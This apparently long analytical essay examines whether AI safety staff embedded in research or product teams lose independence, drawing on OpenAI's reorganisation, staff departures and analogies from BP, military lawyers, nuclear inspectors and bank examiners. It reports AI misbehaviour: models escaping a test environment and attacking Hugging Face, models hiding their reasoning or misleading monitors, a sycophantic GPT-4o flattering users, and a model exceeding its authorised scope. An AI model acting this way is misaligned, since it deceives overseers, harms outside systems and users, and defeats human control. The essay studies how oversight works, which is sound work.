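Critics say that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay or block a product than one that reports separately. aidatumpoint's newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* adds that Chen's memo describes speed as the source of the problem but treats it as something safety staff can't reduce.

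The parts of the memo that Zeff quotes don't bar safety staff from slowing a release. But the numbers that support Chen also support his critics, because an engineer who asks for a late repair will meet more resistance if it now takes up half the release cycle instead of a sixth. In the model of reporting used earlier, she then has more to lose by speaking up, so she needs to be surer of a fault before she mentions it. Involving safety staff earlier wouldn't solve this for every fault, because nobody can see how a model handles a browser or a company's files until it has access to them. For faults that appear only then, the safety staff still have to stop a launch in its last days, and their own vice-president now has research goals to meet as well.

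Shorter cycles would also speed up the drift that Moore and colleagues describe. Over four launches, Nadia's team went from accepting 2.25% on the hidden-instruction test to accepting 5.5%. Four launches would take two years at one every 180 days, and eight months at one every 60.

Another objection to having one executive run both safety and research is that it may leave no record of disagreements between them. Suppose a head of safety wants another month of testing and a head of research refuses. If they are equals, one of them has to take the matter to someone above them both, and there will probably be an e-mail about it. If one person runs both groups, she can decide alone that two weeks is enough. She may be right, but an outsider who later looked for evidence that managers had overruled the safety staff might find only her plan, which would look the same whether she had weighed the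 risk fairly or given way to the schedule.

aidatumpoint also claims that the merger put safety further from the decisions that set the pace of releases. That depends on whom Heidecke reported to before July, which neither Zeff nor The Next Web says. If he already answered to Chen, the merger added one manager between the head of safety and the chief research officer. If he answered to somebody outside research, the safety staff lost an independent route to the top but moved closer to the people who train the models.

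Events since July don't clearly favour either side. In early August, OpenAI slowed its next model after finding that its ability to carry out cyberattacks had reached what the company called a critical threshold. So a company with merged research and safety teams could still delay a model. However, OpenAI had written its rules for such thresholds before the merger, and was under intense scrutiny because its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has not said who decided to slow the model. A better test would be a delay that nobody outside the company was asking for, over a risk with no preset limit.

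The Hugging Face attack doesn't count as evidence against the merger. According to The Next Web, the breakout had run for months before anyone noticed it, so it began under the old structure.

### Who settles a disagreement

In July, OpenAI moved its safety teams under research leaders, not product managers. Brockman, who runs the product side, took on product responsibilities in April 2026, when the previous head went on medical leave, and kept them after she stepped down, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). The two sides still seemed separate months later, when OpenAI broke up its robotics team. According to Ryan's *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*, the researchers would go to Chen and the people working on applications and hardware to Brockman.

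One way to see what a reporting line changes is to find the first manager with authority over both sides of a dispute.

| Who disagrees | First manager over both sides |
|---|---|
| Nadia and Paul's team, when Nadia reports to Paul | Paul |
| OpenAI's safety staff and a research team under Glaese | Glaese |
| OpenAI's safety staff and another of Chen's research teams | Chen |
| OpenAI's safety staff and a product team | Someone above both Chen and Brockman, or Brockman himself if Chen answers to him |

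The last row is uncertain because PYMNTS repeats a CNBC report that Brockman had become OpenAI's "new second-in-command", without saying whether that gives him authority over Chen.

The July merger probably changed little for disputes about products, such as how much of a user's e-mail an assistant may read, because the safety staff and the product team had different bosses before it and still do. It may have changed a good deal for disputes about models, such as whether to stop a training run. OpenAI builds its models in its research organisation, so that organisation is the host for staff who check models. Chen is presumably judged on how good the models are and how soon they arrive, much as Paul is judged on features. Glaese's position is less like Paul's, since she was head of alignment before the merger and has safety in her title. With that background, she may defend a delay that a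 product manager would not.

The memo may not cover every safety engineer at OpenAI either. The company advertised its API Safety job in its core product and platform organisation. If the engineer in that job still reports to a product manager, her situation is similar to Nadia's, whatever happened to the central safety teams.

Product leadership seems to have more influence over security, the work of protecting the company's systems and containing its models during tests. In *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), anonymous OpenAI employees said that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. If they are right, Brockman, who is responsible for ChatGPT, also helps decide how carefully the company contains a model that is about to become a product.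 The employees didn't say which of the two makes the final decisions, and Stuckey's job gives him a reason to argue for caution.

None of these arrangements is capture, because staff under Glaese could report every fault they find and still lose some of the arguments. To check for capture, an investigator could take flaws that OpenAI's safety staff rated in the first half of 2026 and similar flaws that they rated a year later, remove the dates, and ask outside engineers to rate them all. If the staff had become more lenient relative to the outsiders, the merger would be a possible cause. If they had become stricter, the merger could still have made them more lenient than they would otherwise have been, because the Hugging Face attack came to light in the same month as the merger and must have frightened many of them.

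### Ratings, bonuses and the power to overrule

Zeff and The Next Web describe who reports to whom, but neither says who writes a safety engineer's performance review, how OpenAI sets her bonus, or which managers meet to compare ratings. When journalists write that one person reports to another, they usually mean the solid line, to the person's formal manager. If so, Jain rates the leaders for cyber and biological risk, Glaese rates Jain, and Chen rates Glaese, with no product manager involved.

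The meeting where managers compare staff for ratings might matter more to a junior engineer than the reporting lines. Before the merger, safety managers at OpenAI may have compared safety staff only with one another. If they now share a meeting with research managers, an engineer who held up a model for three weeks could be competing for a top rating with a colleague who made the model better at mathematics. The company could avoid this at almost no expense by keeping a separate meeting and a separate number of top ratings for safety staff. OpenAI's new outside assessors could usefully ask whether it has done so, if their agreements let them ask about pay.

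More is known about who can overrule the safety staff. OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can review their decisions. Holmes reported that when the board created the committee in May 2024, its members were the chief executive, Sam Altman, and three other directors, half of the eight-person board. Altman would have been reviewing decisions he had made or approved. This was more than two years before the merger, and the committee's membership may have changed since.

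Both bodies were still in place in October 2026, when three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed addressed an open letter to them, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. A safety engineer who thinks that Glaese or Chen has misjudged a risk can therefore take the concern to either body, though whether she would depends partly on what she thinks happened to those three. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute. One of them, Tomek Korbak, wrote that he learned in a meeting with the head of safety that the company no longer trusted him, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Whatever the reason for the dismissals, his account shows that a head of safety can take part in dismissing staff. An engineer who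 no longer formally reports to a product manager still depends on another manager in the same company.

Safety staff also have some protection because they can leave for another laboratory. OpenAI recruited its head of preparedness from Anthropic, so at least at senior levels companies value a reputation earned at a competitor. An engineer with such a reputation risks less by annoying her manager. The protection is probably weaker for junior staff, whose work other laboratories haven't seen.

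### Comparing laboratories

OpenAI's organization chart does not show how Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI arrange their safety staff, and a team's name is a poor guide at any company. Comparing the companies requires knowing who reviews the performance of the staff who test each model, who is the first manager they share with the people training it, and whether a written objection still stands after that manager rejects it.

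Even a safety head who reports directly to the chief executive could fail on the last of these. Chief executives answer for revenue as well as safety, and one who settles disagreements in conversation leaves no more of a record than Glaese would. Reporting to the chief executive does make it harder for a research or product manager to stop a warning before it reaches the top. The reporting line may hardly matter in a small laboratory, where the chief executive might know everyone who trains or tests the models.

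Ranking the companies by their accidents would not help much either. Frenkel and colleagues write that Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their models escaped test environments and attacked other systems, and that OpenAI's models account for the largest known number of worrying incidents. A company that looks harder for incidents, or lets outsiders investigate them, will have more known ones. The comparison would also need the number of tests each company ran. If one company had twelve escapes in 60,000 test runs and another had three in 5,000, the second would have a quarter as many escapes but three times the rate.

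## AI laboratories: release decisions and what staff have said

An organisation chart shows which manager can overrule a safety engineer, but not what that manager does when a launch is close. OpenAI has described one launch in unusual detail because the product worked badly after release and the company had to withdraw it.

### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please people. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. A few days later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained how the update had got through its review.

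| Step in the review | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Expert testing | The impressions of experienced staff who talked to the model | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | Presumably a pass, since a failure could block the launch |
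| A/B test | The reactions of a small number of users who received the new version | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI had to weigh the testers' impressions against all the other results. It launched because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and the A/B test over the testers.

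On this account the testers were not captured. Some of them noticed a problem and said so, and the launch went ahead anyway. But OpenAI didn't say how many had doubts, whether any recommended a delay, or who decided to launch. A tester who was sure the update was harmful but didn't want to delay it might also have chosen wording as mild as "slightly off".

The testers also missed the main fault, which was sycophancy. Staff had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody explicitly raised it during testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The testers may have grown used to a model that flattered people a little more with each version. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, so there had been time for this to happen. Or they may have had too few conversations in which flattery does damage. Outsiders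 could help settle this by comparing the five versions without knowing their order. If they found a steady rise in flattery that the testers had never mentioned, the first explanation would be the better one.

The testers were model designers, so they were closer to the host team than Nadia is. Their doubts are still the closest thing in OpenAI's account to an objection from a safety engineer, and the company had little idea how much weight to give them. Suppose testers had felt uneasy about eight of the last 20 updates, and two of those eight had turned out badly while the other twelve had all gone well. Their unease would be right a quarter of the time, and acting on it every time would delay six harmless updates to stop two bad ones. That might be worthwhile, but a company can't judge unless it also records doubts about launches that went well.

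The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and its A/B tests also count those ratings, so a model that has learned to win approval will do well on them. The test also had little chance of detecting rare harm. If the update seriously harmed one user in 10,000 each week, a trial with 20,000 people would include about two of them, and both might have clicked thumbs-up. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the same rate would mean 50,000 people a week.

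OpenAI already had researchers working on emotional reliance and on models that mirror their users, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. This detail supports embedding safety staff, because a specialist who sat with the ChatGPT team might have brought a suitable test to the review.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is a matter of judgement and the A/B test looks good. This gives testers' impressions more influence. Under the old rules, a tester risked little by reporting a vague doubt, because it seldom delayed anything. If such a doubt can now stop a release, the host team has more reason to care what she writes and to resent it.

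### A release that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told NPR that the delay was a good decision (WBOI, *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*, 2026). She understood the company to be saying that it had thought it was ready and was no longer sure.

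Somebody ran those tests and reported an unwelcome result, and leaders acted on it with the release only weeks away, which is the opposite of capture. But the decision was easier than the one in 2025. Staff who can show that a model exceeds its permissions don't need their managers to trust their impressions, whereas the GPT-4o testers did. OpenAI was also under pressure after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Toner described the leading companies as locked in a race, and asked whether the public could trust a company with a competitor close behind to weigh risks as the public would. OpenAI could answer part of that question by identifying a launch it has blocked since 2025 on testers' impressions alone.

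### Twelve safety reports

David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework. He resigned after three and a half years, and The Atlantic published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" on 3 October 2026. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* describes him as a prominent leader on the Safety Systems team, so he worked in the central safety function, not a product team.

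Robinson traces the problem to OpenAI's success with iterative deployment, its name for releasing models, looking for trouble and improving its safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes passages from TechCrunch in which he argues that this method guarantees periodic failures, and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. He thinks people who have succeeded through great confidence find humility difficult and start out believing they can solve problems as they arise.

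The belief that problems can be fixed after release could change a safety engineer's judgement without anyone pressuring her. Nadia wrote "acceptable with monitoring" when she closed her objection to the browsing assistant. If everyone around her expected to fix whatever the monitoring found, she could have written it sincerely, and she would have been wrong only about harms that nobody could repair.

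Robinson wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care, a remark that The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* also reports. Twelve launches in three and a half years is an average of one every three and a half months. Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* quotes him calling his colleagues smart and hard-working and saying that they try to make good choices. His complaint fits a safety engineer who runs out of time better than one who hides a finding.

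The safety reports give some evidence against capture. According to the newsletter thezvi, the report on GPT-6 Astra, with Robinson as lead writer, is full of alarming results for anyone who reads it closely. If so, the people who wrote it did not soften the findings, and the problem was what the company did with them.

Robinson's own part is harder to judge. In an NPR interview published by WBOI as *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said he had joined to build useful tools, such as ones to help people manage their calendars. He also said that iterative deployment worked well for chatbots, and that the need for rigour had greatly increased within a few months. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he said that he should have stayed to fight for fundamental change, but that the company's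 pace made this next to impossible.

Thezvi disputes that the need is new, arguing that a company has to prepare for future models and that mundane safety failures had already limited what AI could do for years. The GPT-4o update supports this objection, since GPT-4o was a chatbot and, under a trial-and-error approach, the update reached users before anyone had tested it for sycophancy. Robinson may have changed his mind because the models changed, which would be a good response to evidence. Or he may have accepted too much in the early years and still remember doing so as reasonable.

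Robinson's wider outlook moved away from the company's interest. According to Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, which discusses his interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, he arrived in 2023 sceptical of both the enthusiasts and the people who predict catastrophe. After three years at the company, he could no longer be sure that those predicting catastrophe were wrong. The article also suggests that nobody can work somewhere for that long without absorbing many of its assumptions, and it finds some of them in the way Robinson and Klein talked about intelligence and "rogue behavior". One of these assumptions is that AI may soon become extremely powerful, and believing this can make a person more worried as easily as less.

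Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until October 2024, wrote in response to Robinson that he regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment, because it had given "license to sloppiness". He said that learning from real use was fine, but that companies were releasing products with flaws they already knew about, which sped up shipping but not learning. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that iterative deployment had been a huge success, and that if models are now too dangerous to scale much further, the industry will have learned this through iterative deployment. Brundage was describing the effect of iterative deployment on the whole industry, and didn't say that he had misjudged any particular launch.

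Another OpenAI employee, Joshua Achiam, agreed with the core of Robinson's criticism under his own name. So at least some employees can criticise OpenAI's safety practices publicly without resigning first.

Robinson wants AI companies to hire people with safety experience from other fields. As far as he knows, he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had worked on aircraft or reactor safety. Such people might resist capture better because they would still care what their old profession thought of them. Hiring them wouldn't be enough by itself, since NASA and Boeing employed many aerospace engineers and still had trouble keeping safety checks independent.

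### "Within myself"

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, had resigned earlier, in May 2024, after a long disagreement with the company's leaders over priorities. He wrote that safety had come second to "shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He is one of the clearest examples of a safety leader whom managers overruled after he argued his case.

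Mrinank Sharma's departure is more relevant to the question of changed judgement. He headed the Safeguards Research team at Anthropic and resigned in February 2026. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that he gave no specific reason for leaving, but said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Tech Brew (2026) reports that he had constantly felt "pressures to set aside what matters most". Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026) gives the fullest version of his remark about values, in which he says he had seen the difficulty "within myself", within the organisation and in society at large.

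Few safety leaders have publicly said anything like Sharma's "within myself". Moore and colleagues' theory of moral seduction would predict that most people don't notice the pull, so someone who notices it has at least partly escaped it. But Sharma didn't describe a finding he had softened or a risk he had come to accept, and he might have meant that he gave way or that he only felt tempted. His sentence also covers the whole of society, which makes it weak evidence about the effect of working close to a product.

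Sharma, Leike and Robinson all led research or central safety teams. An engineer in a role like OpenAI's API Safety job works among the people shipping the product, so she would be a better witness to the effects of embedding, but far fewer people would hear her if she resigned.

### Who leaves and who stays

People who resign in protest can't have been captured when they left, because a captured engineer either sees no problem or has decided to keep quiet about it. Public resignations are therefore evidence of pressure on staff rather than of capture. Counting them is a poor way to measure even that pressure, because the number also depends on how easily people can find other work, how alarming the technology has become and what they risk by speaking. Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing staff to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company, or lose equity they had already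 earned. The number of critical departures could have risen after that month even if nothing else at OpenAI had changed.

Resignations can also lower a team's average estimate of risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that the number of staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16, as people were "individually giving up". If 14 of the original 30 thought a planned model had a 30% chance of causing serious harm, and the other 16 put it at 10%, the team's average would be about 19%. If the 14 more worried people left, the average would fall to 10% even though nobody had changed their mind.

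The advice reaching the launch review would then have moved towards the company's interest, just as it would if the whole team had been captured. Tracking individuals would not reveal the shift, because each person's ratings would be unchanged. To know whether its safety advice had drifted, a company would have to track both the individuals and the team.

Asked why so many safety researchers had left OpenAI, Sam Altman told the New Yorker that his "vibes" didn't fit with much traditional AI-safety work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. If people leave because they don't fit with the chief executive, those who stay will tend to be the ones who do. They may also think they can achieve more from inside, and some of them may be right.

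Alex Turner resigned from Google DeepMind over its contract with the US military, which he thought lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In an interview with Shapira, *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, he said that people well known inside Google for caring about the ethics of AI "largely didn't act". Turner could see that his colleagues did little, but not why. Some may have withheld their judgement, while others may have agreed with the contract, objected in private or expected to lose. The contract was also a decision for senior leaders, so the episode is weak evidence of how an engineer assesses a product.

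### Three meetings at two o'clock

OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in autumn 2026, shortly before Robinson's essay appeared. According to ynet's *עוד בכיר נוטש את OpenAI ומזהיר*, the company accuses them of sharing sensitive information with outside security specialists. They deny wrongdoing. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch did not report any connection between the dismissals and Robinson's departure.

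The podcast host Rob Wiblin says that all three lost their jobs in simultaneous meetings at 2pm, and that each described being given a different and rather weak reason. OpenAI later said there had been a larger breach of trust but wouldn't give details. Wiblin suspects the original reasons were a pretext, and adds that the Wall Street Journal has traced the dismissals to an investigation into leaks. He wants the public to put more pressure on AI companies, so he isn't neutral, but the changing explanation is a fair point against OpenAI. A leak investigation could also explain the change, since a company might not want to reveal what it knew or how it found out.

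Whoever is right, these researchers were not captured. The effect on their colleagues matters more. Staff who believe that OpenAI dismissed the three for leaking have a reason not to talk to outsiders but can still object inside the company, while staff who believe it dismissed them for being troublesome will see every internal objection as riskier. An unexplained breach of trust is worst for candour, because a cautious engineer who doesn't know which behaviour was punished may avoid both. OpenAI could check its records for this effect. If safety staff filed fewer objections in the three months after the dismissals than in the three months before, on test results of similar severity, they had probably become more afraid to object.

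### Objections from people still inside

Some objections come from current staff. In November 2026, Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI considered some unreleased models too dangerous to release. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* summarises the report, which cites more than two dozen sources. The sources described models that had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that leaders would put profit ahead of safety.

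OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might hold a model back "even when it costs us", and that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any release, which supports Anthropic's second point. An embedded engineer whose only formal say comes at the launch review may get that say too late to prevent that kind of harm.

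These sources are good evidence that close contact with a model doesn't always make people more relaxed about it. Andrew Curran, a commentator on AI, wrote that attitudes among people he knew at the laboratories had begun to shift in June, as models became more persistent and did better in internal tests. He was relying on his own acquaintances, but capture would shift attitudes the other way. Some of the sources may also have been speaking against their financial interest, because employees who own shares could lose money if the public comes to think their company's models are uncontrollable.

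But two dozen people are a small part of the staff at two large companies, and journalists are more likely to hear from worried employees than from satisfied ones. It is also unclear how many of them worked in safety, or whether they had raised the same objections in a launch review. An engineer who tells a reporter that a model is too dangerous, and files "acceptable with monitoring" the same week, has withheld her judgement from the people who make the decision. Only the companies' review records would show whether anyone wrote these objections down.

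A similar selection effect hides the successes of embedding. The prominent public claims that embedding gives safety staff more influence come from managers, such as Mark Chen in his account of OpenAI's merger of research and safety. An embedded engineer who persuades her team to drop a dangerous feature in its first week has no reason to resign and no dramatic story to tell. She may not be allowed to describe the feature. So public testimony probably omits many of the engineers for whom embedding worked, along with most of those it captured.

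Exit interviews with everyone who leaves would reach more of both groups. An outside assessor could contact former safety staff six months after they left, including those who left for a better salary or a shorter commute, and show them test results from launches they had worked on. If they now rated the risks higher than they had at the time, and engineers who had never worked there agreed with the new ratings, their old team had probably influenced their judgement. Asking whether they had ever talked their team out of something would add one question.

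## Embedded people whose pay and career are decided elsewhere

An engineer who has left a host team can speak freely about it because she no longer needs its approval. Military lawyers, nuclear inspectors and bank examiners have much of that freedom while still on the job. They work beside the people they advise or check, but somebody else largely controls their careers. If a host captured people only by controlling their pay, these people would judge much as an outsider does. Any remaining drift toward the host's views must have another cause, such as friendship, a need for the host's cooperation, or pressure from their own managers.

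They also differ from safety engineers in training, legal powers and much else, so comparing them can suggest causes but can't measure their size.

### BP's safety experts

An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. Five years later, a blowout at the company's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and caused an enormous oil spill.

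According to Engineers Ireland's *Texas City refinery explosion a system designed for disaster*, BP had treated its sites as freestanding commercial organisations, and the little oversight headquarters gave them was mostly about cutting costs. It centralised financial performance but not process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and large leaks). Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who wrote books about the Texas City and Macondo disasters, says that BP's safety experts had very little power before Macondo. In the passage, which appears in Understanding Society's *Safety culture or safety behavior?* (2018), he says they answered to commercial managers, who tended to put production ahead of engineering excellence.

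Hopkins also thought this structure settled trade-offs too low in the organization. When an engineer at a site proposed a better practice, a line manager immediately weighed it against production and cost, so senior people might never see the engineering advice on its own. If Nadia tells Paul the assistant needs a filter, and Paul decides it would slow replies too much, Ruth may hear only that the team considered a filter.

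In September 2010 BP announced a new Safety & Operational Risk function under Mark Bly, who would report directly to the incoming chief executive, Bob Dudley. According to SHP's *BP launches new safety unit* (2010), the function would have its own experts inside exploration projects, refineries and other operating units, with authority to intervene in all of BP's technical activities. These experts would report outside the units where they worked.

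BP had also made a central safety appointment after Texas City, but that did not prevent Macondo. A company spokesman said Bly's role would be stronger because his representatives in each business unit could step in when practices fell short of BP's standards (Claims Journal, 2010). An AI company could repeat BP's earlier mistake by appointing a prominent head of safety while leaving its embedded safety engineers under product managers.

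The Chemical Engineer (2024) recommends a stricter version of the same design, in which the head of each safety function reports directly to the chief executive. Safety staff take an active part in business units, but their performance evaluations depend on satisfying senior people in their own reporting line, and their bonuses are restricted. For Nadia, this would mean that Ruth writes her review and that her bonus doesn't rise when the browsing assistant sells well.

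Hopkins writes that the "voices of safety" at BP have been powerful since Macondo and that the board hears them. This is an expert's judgment, not a measurement. BP's own counts of serious leaks fell in the years after the spill, but the company also sold refineries, including Texas City, and accepted outside monitors as part of a criminal plea, either of which could also have reduced the count.

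It also seems that, under the old structure, engineers still saw the risk but managers overruled or never consulted them. BP's reform is therefore weaker evidence that a separate reporting line keeps embedded experts' judgement independent than that it can give them more power. BP could investigate whether their judgement stays independent by comparing how often each expert intervened in their first and fifth years in a unit, and by having engineers from another unit review a sample of the decisions not to intervene.

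### Lawyers in combat units

American combat units deploy with military lawyers, called judge advocates, who advise commanders on matters such as whether an attack would be lawful. For *Military Lawyers on the Battlefield* (2010), the law professor Laura Dickinson interviewed judge advocates about their deployments, and used research on how organisations get people to follow rules to explain what made the lawyers effective. She identified four conditions: they worked closely with commanders and troops, were strongly committed to the rules, belonged to a separate hierarchy, and could help get people rewarded or punished.

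Working closely with the troops lets a lawyer hear about an operation while the commander is still planning it. The other conditions help keep that closeness from turning into deference.

The separate hierarchy has legal force. Senior military lawyers recommend where judge advocates serve, and a judge advocate can take a question directly to the lawyer of a higher command. Since 2004, federal law has barred Defense Department officials from interfering with the independent legal advice that judge advocates give commanders. Commanders keep some influence because they may still contribute to a lawyer's written evaluation. The closest equivalent to the direct channel for Nadia would be a right to ask Ruth for a ruling without Paul's permission, which would cost the company almost nothing.

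The punishments are harder to copy. A commander who orders an unlawful attack can face a court martial, so a judge advocate's warning is also about the commander's own legal risk. Paul rarely risks more than poor quarterly results. The conditions reinforce one another, and we can't tell from Dickinson's interviews whether a separate hierarchy would do much good without the threat of punishment. In Ahlawat and colleagues' interviews, too, a lawyer's opinion that something was legally required could override technology executives.

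Dickinson's witnesses were also describing their own work. A judge advocate who had adopted the commander's view of every target would probably report being trusted and consulted, as a good one would.

### Seven years at a nuclear plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates nuclear power in the United States, stations resident inspectors at every working nuclear plant. The inspectors have offices on site and live nearby. They are federal employees and may not own shares in the utilities the NRC regulates. Plant owners pay for most of the agency's budget through fees, but they can't choose their inspectors or set NRC salaries. Gujarat's central pool separated polluting factories from their auditors in much the same way.

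The NRC lets a resident inspector stay at one plant for no more than seven years, to protect the inspector's objectivity. Someone who has known the plant's staff for a decade may trust them too readily or stop noticing a long-standing fault.

Seven years is long compared with the four launches in which Nadia's team went from accepting 2.25% to 5.5%. But reactors are complicated, and American ones differ a good deal from each other. If an inspector needs a year to learn a plant, learning takes up about 14% of a seven-year posting and half of a two-year one.

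There is little published evidence on whether the limit works. One test would compare an inspector's last year at a plant with the successor's first. If familiarity makes inspectors less vigilant, the number of findings should jump when the new one arrives. The comparison would need many plants, because a jump at one might only mean that the new inspector was stricter. The economist Jonathan Feinstein, who studied nuclear inspections in the 1980s, estimated substantial differences between inspectors in how many violations they detected.

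The drawbacks of rotation are easier to see. The NRC loses much of what an inspector knows about a particular plant, and the inspector's family has to move. Some experienced inspectors will probably prefer to leave the job.

One of the NRC's most serious failures was at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers found that boric acid had eaten a hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner liner to hold back the pressure. Resident inspectors had worked at the plant while the corrosion developed. An NRC task force blamed the plant's owner, poor follow-up of experience at other plants, and the agency's failure to put together information it already had. These findings resemble the weakness of NASA's safety staff before the loss of Challenger more than capture.

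At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, the clearest sign that regulators favored the owner came from officials who didn't work on site. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff had wanted reactors like Davis-Besse to shut down for inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let this one run until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency made that decision largely to limit the owner's costs, but its chairman rejected that conclusion. If the inspector general was right, rotating the resident inspectors would not have helped, because officials elsewhere in the agency made the decision.

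### Examiners at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, a regional arm of the American central bank, supervises some of the largest banks on Wall Street and has placed examiners inside them. The New York Fed pays these examiners, and the banks have no say in the examiners' performance ratings.

In 2009, after the financial crisis, New York Fed president William Dudley asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine what had gone wrong with the bank's supervision. Beim's internal report criticised supervisors for deferring too much to the banks they oversaw. It also criticised the New York Fed's culture, in which staff weakened their warnings because they feared contradicting their superiors and looked for consensus. One employee described seeing capture set in within three weeks on the job.

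That is a single remark, but three weeks is too short for a gradual slide in standards or for a deep friendship. The vehicle inspectors Pierce and Snyder studied changed about as quickly, becoming more lenient within a month of moving to a lenient garage. The newcomer may have copied how colleagues behaved.

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in late 2011 and worked on its supervision of Goldman Sachs. The Fed dismissed her about seven months later. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published parts of the recordings in September 2014.

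In one recording, the examiners discuss a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander that a senior supervisor had called legal but shady. After they questioned Goldman about it, one of them worried about discouraging the bank from disclosing such things in future. This worry had nothing to do with pay. Examiners learn much of what they know from the bank, so they have a reason to keep it talking, and they can sincerely believe that softer questions lead to better supervision. Nadia faces the same choice whenever she wonders whether a blunt objection will get her left out of the next design meeting.

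Before her dismissal, Segarra had concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She says her superiors pressed her to change the finding and she refused. The New York Fed said it "categorically rejects" the allegations about the integrity of its supervision and that it bases personnel decisions on performance. A judge had already dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds that didn't settle whether Goldman's policy was adequate. Segarra chose what to record, and her superiors may honestly have thought Goldman's existing policies were good enough.

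Even by Segarra's account, her own managers, not Goldman, overruled and dismissed her. A separate reporting line protects an examiner from the host, but not from a supervisor who wants to stay on good terms with it. Ruth could become that kind of supervisor if she needs Paul's cooperation on other products.

Banks can also influence examiners as possible future employers, because Wall Street usually pays better than the Fed. An examiner might respond by being lenient or by building a reputation for toughness, since banks also hire people who know what a strict examiner will look for. We can't tell from the recordings which effect was stronger.

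### Outside evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI's new assessors are further removed from the host because they work for other organisations. In September 2026, as the scale of the Hugging Face attack became clear, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same with "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why such access would matter. Outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, but the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development.

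On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. Apollo Research tests whether models scheme against their developers, and METR measures what AI systems can do and how they might get out of control. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, studies model behaviour, and Goodfire builds tools for examining the inside of a model.

| Assessor | Main task | A restriction on its work |
|---|---|---|
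| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | It can talk only to staff whom OpenAI has authorised |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
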